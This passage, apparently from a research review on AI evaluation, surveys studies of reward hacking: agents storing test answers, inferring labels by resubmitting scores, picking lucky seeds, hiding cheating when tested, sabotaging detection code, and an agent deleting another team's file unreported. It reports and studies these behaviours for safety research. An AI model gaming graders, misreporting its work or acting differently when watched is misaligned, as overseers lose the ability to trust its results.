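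If the evaluator wanted to know how well Astra could choose moves, the 19 wins did not measure its chess ability. NIST takes this approach to evaluations in general, treating a score as invalid if the model used a shortcut that goes against what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model understood that intention.

We would need more evidence to accuse the model of knowingly breaking a rule. Astra may have treated the available software as part of its ability, especially since OpenAI trained it to use tools. Its failure to mention the engine counts against it, but does not prove that it knew the engine was off limits. The change in its behaviour after the definition suggests that the wording caused much of the problem. The accusation would be stronger against an agent that broke an explicit rule, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did in *ImpossibleBench* when it rewrote a test after being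 told not to modify any tests.

Unclear tasks can inflate cheating rates across a whole benchmark. Gabor and colleagues set aside nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. On these, OpenAI's Codex stored test answers in its program four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. On the 145 clear problems, their rates were 0.7%, 2.1% and 0%, respectively. For some of the nine, the required answer was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without storing the answers or changing the tests.

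Clearer instructions do not always stop reward hacking. In METR's 2025 experiment, asking a model not to reward hack made little difference. Zhong and colleagues told models more specifically to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1%, but o3's fell only from over 85% to 33%. On larger software projects, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

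A developer with a disputed case can therefore state the rule plainly, confirm that an honest solution is possible, and run fresh tasks. If the shortcut disappears, the original instruction probably contributed to it. If the shortcut continues, a misunderstanding is much less likely to be the cause.

That does not make the first result harmless. In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long argues that users need to know in advance that a model will do what they intend. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt to find short ones that worked. This was possible only because Hoang already knew about the chess engine.

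## Checking a claimed advance in alignment research

Researchers can overfit to a metric without training a model on it. A team developing a new method usually picks a metric, tries many variations and keeps the one that scores highest. That variation may really be better, or it may have scored highest by luck or because it fits peculiarities of the test data. Even entirely honest researchers can be misled this way, because choosing variations by score favors anything that raises the score.

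*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks significant. AI agents make the problem worse because they can make hundreds of attempts in a few days. In one experiment, Claude-based research agents had access to the validation data, which developers use to compare versions, and were told to maximise their score on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they scored over 10% better on that data than on data kept aside.

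Those instructions made overfitting more likely. In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same problem in agents that were supposed to make a real advance in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do. To study this, researchers let a small model play the human supervisor and a larger model play the system under supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the experiment, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out its three steps:

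1. Train the small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train the large model on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

A student that merely imitates the teacher will copy its mistakes. The hope is that the larger model already knows enough to work out what the teacher was getting at and do better. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far it gets:

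PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student with 64.6% accuracy has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.23. A student with 79.4% accuracy has a PGR of 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

PGR is a proxy for how well a method draws out what a strong model knows when only weak supervision is available, but any other way of getting the right answers raises it just as much.

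### How nine agents reached 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to raise PGR on a task that involved picking the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

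Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and could share findings with the others on a forum. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces. To score an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Agents could submit predictions as many times as they liked.

The two scores were not achieved on equal terms, because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents started with that work and were free to invent new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, also says the researchers chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success.

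### Four shortcuts

The researchers had tried to remove patterns that a method could exploit. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level. The agents still found four kinds of shortcut, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some agents found patterns in the data that indicated which answers were likely to be correct. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, where several language models had written the programs, an agent worked out how to group the programs by model and which groups tended to be correct.

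**Lucky seeds.** A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, so the same method gives slightly different models with different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 70%, and its measured accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 20 seeds will score about 72.8% on average. With the teacher and ceiling above, that raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.64 without any improvement in the method.

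*AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automated experiments with recommender systems, describes how errors can build up when a lucky result is mistaken for an improvement. Once that result becomes the new baseline, every later candidate starts from it.

**Labels inferred from scores.** An agent can find the correct answer to a test question by changing its prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the PGR rises or falls. With 1,000 test questions and the 20-point gap above, one changed prediction moves PGR by 0.005. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Five corrections would add at most 0.025 to the PGR in this example, but an agent with unlimited submissions could recover every answer in the test.

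When the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program to get the answer. This is good practice in ordinary software work, but it defeats the purpose of the experiment, which stands in for situations where the supervisor cannot check answers this way.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers also tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Even a 0.97 earned without hacking is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could use the test scores to choose between ideas.

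### Trying the ideas on new data

The researchers took two ideas the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to add or remove parts of the method.

| | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea from the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second idea | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best idea therefore did not depend only on a quirk of the chat data. It scored much lower on coding, but still about twice the best that people had achieved. The second idea made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics, so this failure showed where the method could be expected to work.

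### Trying an idea on a production model

Anthropic then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training systems and data about which chatbot answers people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

The method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's judgment.

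Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.21,

so the method changes the label to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52% chance, the probability for A is 0.68 and the teacher's label stands. The researchers found that the strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, and they did not try the alternatives.

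This result provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the production test used a different idea, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. Anthropic's shorter account and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested idea as the agents' most effective.

### Why shortcuts passed the out-of-distribution tests

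Every task also had an out-of-distribution test, with questions that differed from those used in training. The mathematics questions came from AIME, an American competition for school students, and the coding questions were harder problems from the same collection. High-scoring ideas based on patterns in the data passed these tests too.

The likely reason is that the new questions left the patterns in place. Suppose six of ten attempts at an ordinary mathematics problem are right. On a harder problem only three are right, but the other seven all give different wrong answers. The right answer is still the most common one, so the shortcut works on both. One can probably still tell which model wrote a program when the coding problem is harder, and running the program works at any level of difficulty. The pneumonia program would likewise have passed a test on difficult scans from the hospitals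 it had been trained on.

The agents' scores also covered the out-of-distribution questions. An agent that tried many seeds or ideas was therefore selecting for good results on those questions, so they were no longer a held-out test.

A new test is useful only if the shortcut fails on it, and such a test is hard to design when nobody knows what the shortcut is. The researchers recommend letting agents develop ideas on several datasets at once, then testing those ideas on new datasets. Someone also needs to read the method, because that would have exposed the agents that ran the code, while testing them on new programs would not.

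### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

The new design closed some of the earlier loopholes. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer at a time. They had to describe each method in writing before seeing its score, and an AI monitor compared the description with the code. Each kind of failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to work on, plus one that they never saw.

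For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40%. If the method makes no progress on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

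The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Three further checks supported them:

- On the unseen benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.
- The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another to provoke bad behaviour. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every case.

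Petri is the strongest of these checks because it is a different kind of test from the benchmarks. The researchers also used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit, but they did not use the main Petri results to select anything.

For two failures, they audited methods from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

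| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already showed nearly all the improvement in the audit. From there to the top, benchmark scores kept rising but behaviour in the audit hardly changed. This could be the start of over-optimisation, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which.

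The study's check on general ability was also weak. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later version of the report, says the methods "largely" preserve capability, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably".

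### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards, and they do not treat the comparison with people as direct. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

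In Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The agents' figure is their best result averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

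### How far to trust automated research

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical for problems with a clear, measurable outcome. Their argument is partly about cost. An agent-hour cost about $22 in their study, and people can use the time they save on well-defined problems to work on vaguer ones that need human judgement. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

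*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) supports the claim for problems of this kind. In it, agents wrote software to detect and divide up passages in recordings of Quran recitation. The best program came from a one-hour run and did about ten times better on held-out data than a program people had developed over months. It has replaced that program in the application.

The case for caution is that much of alignment research has no measurable outcome against which to check a claimed advance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose the mistakes that reviewers miss, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system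 is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also warn about combining evidence from studies that may share the same errors. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a model is safe. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may be worth little more than one study. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

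Chen and colleagues answer that their agents worked on a safer kind of problem, because methods were judged on benchmarks fixed in advance. That is a fair reply about the search for methods, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Their own results suggest that people now contribute more to that decision than to the search, since starting agents from a human idea made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs that had one and 30 that did not.

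Building a good test still seems to benefit from human direction. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents create benchmarks for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on a benchmark that an agent designed alone, which left almost no room to measure improvement. It scored 65.9 and 84.4 on two benchmarks that agents built using detailed directions and source material from people. An agent designed a benchmark alone only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

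### A checklist for research claims

These checks apply whether people or agents developed the method.

1. **Test it on fresh data from several sources.** The new data should differ in how people collected it, not only in difficulty. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap there. On three benchmarks it had not seen, it closed −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4%. A researcher who had tried only the last one would have concluded that the method worked generally.

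2. **Use a different kind of measure.** If the method's developers used fixed questions, try open-ended conversations or have experts read the outputs. Also measure what the method might have sacrificed. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable one closed 22%. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) recommends looking at each part of a result separately, because a higher total can hide damage to a part that matters.

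3. **Limit and report the number of scoring attempts.** A moderate limit is not enough. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict ones, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the hacks. A researcher should therefore keep a final test that returns no scores during development, and use it once. The winner also needs new random seeds, with the average reported instead of the best. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues caught among 1,601 methods, 26 simply resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

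4. **Remove components one at a time.** In weak-to-strong research, replace the teacher's labels with random ones. If the score holds up, the method is not learning from the teacher. It may still be drawing on the strong model's knowledge, so replace that model too. A method that works without either has found another source of answers. Removal can also show which part of a real method matters. On sycophancy, plain training on example answers closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding a term that trains the model towards the outputs of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

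5. **Replicate it at the scale where it will be used.** Someone who did not develop the method should rebuild it from a written description, then try it on a larger model and realistic data. Decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and whether the test could detect it. At about 70% accuracy, separating a gain of half a point from chance takes roughly 67,000 questions per model if the two models answer different questions. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number.

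## Whether less visible cheating means a better-aligned model

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of test runs in which each leading AI company's agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated, while two other models did so in more than half of their runs. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

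| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan counts such overstepping along with tampering and gamed tests, so its rates cover more than inflated scores.

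The lowest rates depend on very few events. A model would average 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though the gap between 4% and 50% is not in doubt.

Like any other score, a cheating rate is a proxy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model may still detect that a scenario looks like a test. It would then get a low rate even if it had stopped cheating only in scenarios that looked like tests.

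### One added line

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this possibility on a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Some runs used the ordinary prompt. In the others, the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
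|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and hardly affected Fable 5.1's. Without the line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than Fable 5.1. That could be a real improvement, or Fable 5.2 may have recognised some of those runs as tests without being told.

peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Such measurements are expensive, so it covered one scenario and one added line, which peralice picked because it had looked the most telling in an earlier experiment. The honeypot was also very obvious and unlike ordinary work. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid.

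The line may also have done more than reveal a test, because telling a model that its behaviour is being assessed hints that how it solves the task matters. Hoang's definition of "your own ability" similarly changed how a model played chess. A control line, such as one saying that a customer cares how the work is done, could help separate the two effects.

peralice's other observations are harder to explain as a response to clearer wording. On an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie in Gray Swan's results. At first peralice took the flagged Fable 5.2 runs for false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

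peralice then tried a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that was not a honeypot but had flaws in its scoring. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and tuned its solution to the test's data. From this, peralice tentatively concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

### Cheating that changes form

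Discouraging one kind of cheating can produce more of another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

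The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test. An auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

A model can also make a stolen answer look less suspicious. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an episode from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

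The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it put through security tests. When testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, less than half of their answers described the behaviour as wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but still carried them out.

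The institute also warns that harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. If the rate halves but each incident does three times as much harm, total harm rises by half.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Cheating in training can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the test. The main evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. Their experiment had three stages:

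1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through the prompt. One trick ends the test program early with a code that signals success.
2. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks that they knew were open to such tricks.
3. They tested it for other bad behaviour, which the training had neither requested nor rewarded.

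The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its results on the other tests got worse. It cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

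The team then applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

These results do not show how often normal training has such effects. The researchers supplied the tricks and selected the vulnerable tasks, so the model got far more practice at cheating than a developer would knowingly allow.

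### Permission to cheat

The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt to tell the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable during training. In one version, researchers asked the model to reward hack whenever it could, saying this would help them understand their environments.

The model still cheated in more than 99% of its attempts at the end of training. But its other misbehaviour was 75–90% lower than that of the model trained without permission to cheat, even though the tests for this misbehaviour did not include the special prompt. A developer who judged the two models by their cheating in training would have seen no difference.

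According to MacDiarmid and colleagues, a pretrained model has already learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. Rewarding the model for forbidden cheating therefore strengthens the other bad behaviour too, as if the model were learning that it is the sort of system that does such things. Giving it permission to cheat breaks this connection, because exploiting a test is not a betrayal when the model has been instructed to do it.

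The comparison supports this explanation well, because the tasks and tricks were the same and only the meaning of the tricks changed. The explanation also fits the sabotage, which the model had never been rewarded for. A model that had only become better at getting high scores would have had little reason to damage a tool for safety research.

Inoculation does not stop a model from learning the tricks, however, so the model may still use them later if a test is weak. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 paper they cite by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, states in its subtitle that common interventions can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model could then pass the usual tests but misbehave when its prompt resembles those from training.

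Some of the spread may also occur simply because the model learns a general method of cheating, without any wider change in its character. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after GPT-4.1 was trained on examples of cheating that did minor harm, its successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the training examples involved no oversight, successful cheating that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. But all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so a general method of cheating could explain both increases.

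Anthropic studied the subject again in August 2026. Faisal summarises its finding as further evidence that models that learn to cheat in training can later become more seriously misaligned.

### Good behaviour for the grader's sake

MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment concerned models that openly cheated. A model that never cheats may still be choosing its actions because of what it believes its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this motive from reward hacking with four cases:

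| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeking** | The model writes a program that fits only the tests, because it concludes that this will score higher | The model considers the same trick but rejects it, because a grader would probably catch it |
| **No reward-seeking** | The CoastRunners boat circles for points without any concept of a grader | The model solves the task as intended and never considers the score |

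The two cases on the right both have a cheating rate of zero, but they differ in what the model would do if it believed that nobody would check or that the grader preferred the trick. To tell them apart, a developer has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

Such a belief may not appear in the model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though there was no mention of grading in the prompt or the written reasoning.

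### Teaching a model that its grader and its developer disagree

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader rewards does not work well either. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did so when the grader and the user conflicted, and wrote the code the user preferred.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the models' beliefs through training. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works like this:

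1. Choose a neutral choice of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model write thousands of documents about a fictional world. In some, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotes. In others, OpenAI's leaders insist on double quotes. The documents include news articles, company memos and academic papers, and describe only what each party wants, not what AI models do.
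3. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks that do not mention either preference.
5. Compare how often each copy uses single quotes.

Suppose the first copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The copies differ only in who they believe wants single quotes, so the 40-point gap shows that the model follows the grader more than the leaders. If both copies used single quotes half the time, the model would follow the grader and the leaders equally.

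The researchers report most of their results as a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. This avoids understating changes near 0% and 100%, where the rate can't move much further. In the example, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.85, so the difference is 1.7.

The documents have to cover both the grader and the users, because a model may assume that they agree. In an early version, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders and taught it only that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leaders must endorse European law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader's taste might follow it because it believed users shared it.

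To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role least well, and the original model already favoured the grader.

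### How the pull of the grader grew during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the released o3. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of style, six pairs of parties and both directions of disagreement.

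Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader influenced the late checkpoints more than the early ones, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the disagreement did not involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some of the others.

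The most serious result came from a test of honesty. An agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| | Broken promises when the grader wants the task finished | Broken promises when the grader wants honesty | Gap |
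|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten.

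The model would have looked fairly honest on a test that measured only the 9%. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a late checkpoint recalled that the leaders considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest refusal. It promised not to use the tool, then used it.

In a second test, an agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The late checkpoint's behaviour again depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted.

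A further check used two models, supplied by Redwood Research, that had been trained to cheat and had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit a test file.

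### How far the o3 result applies

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short and simple tasks. The finetuning could also have changed the models in other ways, although the documents described no behaviour for them to copy.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That is a reason not to treat the o3 result as a general law, but a failure to find the effect is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that on a new model a null result may only mean that the set-up was poor. Olmo's training may also have given it less reason to track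 a grader.

If researchers could measure what makes a trait spread, they could predict which training runs produce reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for this. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

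For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts in a single environment. A trick that works only there can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, the same trick can earn a reward only 10 times, but working out what the grader scores highly may earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts.

Varying the training levels worked for the CoinRun agent, but varied training cannot expose a capable reward-seeker in the same way. The reward-seeker adapts to each new grader and keeps scoring as well as a model whose goal is the task itself.

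### Two explanations for a falling rate

Measured cheating may fall because models cheat less or because they recognise tests more often. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of runs when it believes someone is testing it and in 40% when it does not. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, the measured rate is

0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 40% = 31%.

A new version that recognises three-quarters of the tests but is otherwise unchanged would score 13%. A version that still recognises only a quarter of them but cheats in 16% of the runs it believes are real would also score 13%. If neither suspects a test in ordinary use, the first would still cheat 40% of the time and the second 16%. Researchers could not tell the two versions apart from the benchmark alone, but they could with other experiments.

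| Experiment | If the model has really improved | If it has become better at recognising tests |
|---|---|---|
| Say in the prompt that the task is a test, or that it is real work | Cheating stays low either way | Cheating falls in the "test" and rises in the "real work" |
| Build scenarios from records of real use | Cheating is as rare as in artificial scenarios | Cheating is more common than in artificial scenarios |
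| Weaken the model's internal signs that it is under test | Cheating stays low | Cheating rises |
| Plant opposite beliefs about the grader | The two copies behave alike | The copies follow what each believes the grader wants |

The experiment with planted beliefs measures reward-seeking, which gives a model a reason to behave differently when tested, but it does not show how often the model recognises that it is being tested. A developer would therefore want results from several of these experiments, on many scenarios and with control prompts.

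Researchers can already influence some of the internal signs. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, awareness of a grader is not quite the same as awareness of a test.

The evidence on the newest Claude models partly supports both explanations. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, but the line's large effect and Fable 5.2's misleading descriptions of its code suggest that part of the apparent progress depends on the setting. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

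cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual. It might also take more risks because it believes that the consequences are not real. The 43% therefore makes a low rate of misbehaviour less certain, without showing how much to add to it.

Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across varied scenarios. This is good evidence that the model seldom cheats in tests of this kind, but it doesn't show why. Hoang's chess experiment with the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can behave very differently when the rule is less clear.

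### Reports from ordinary use

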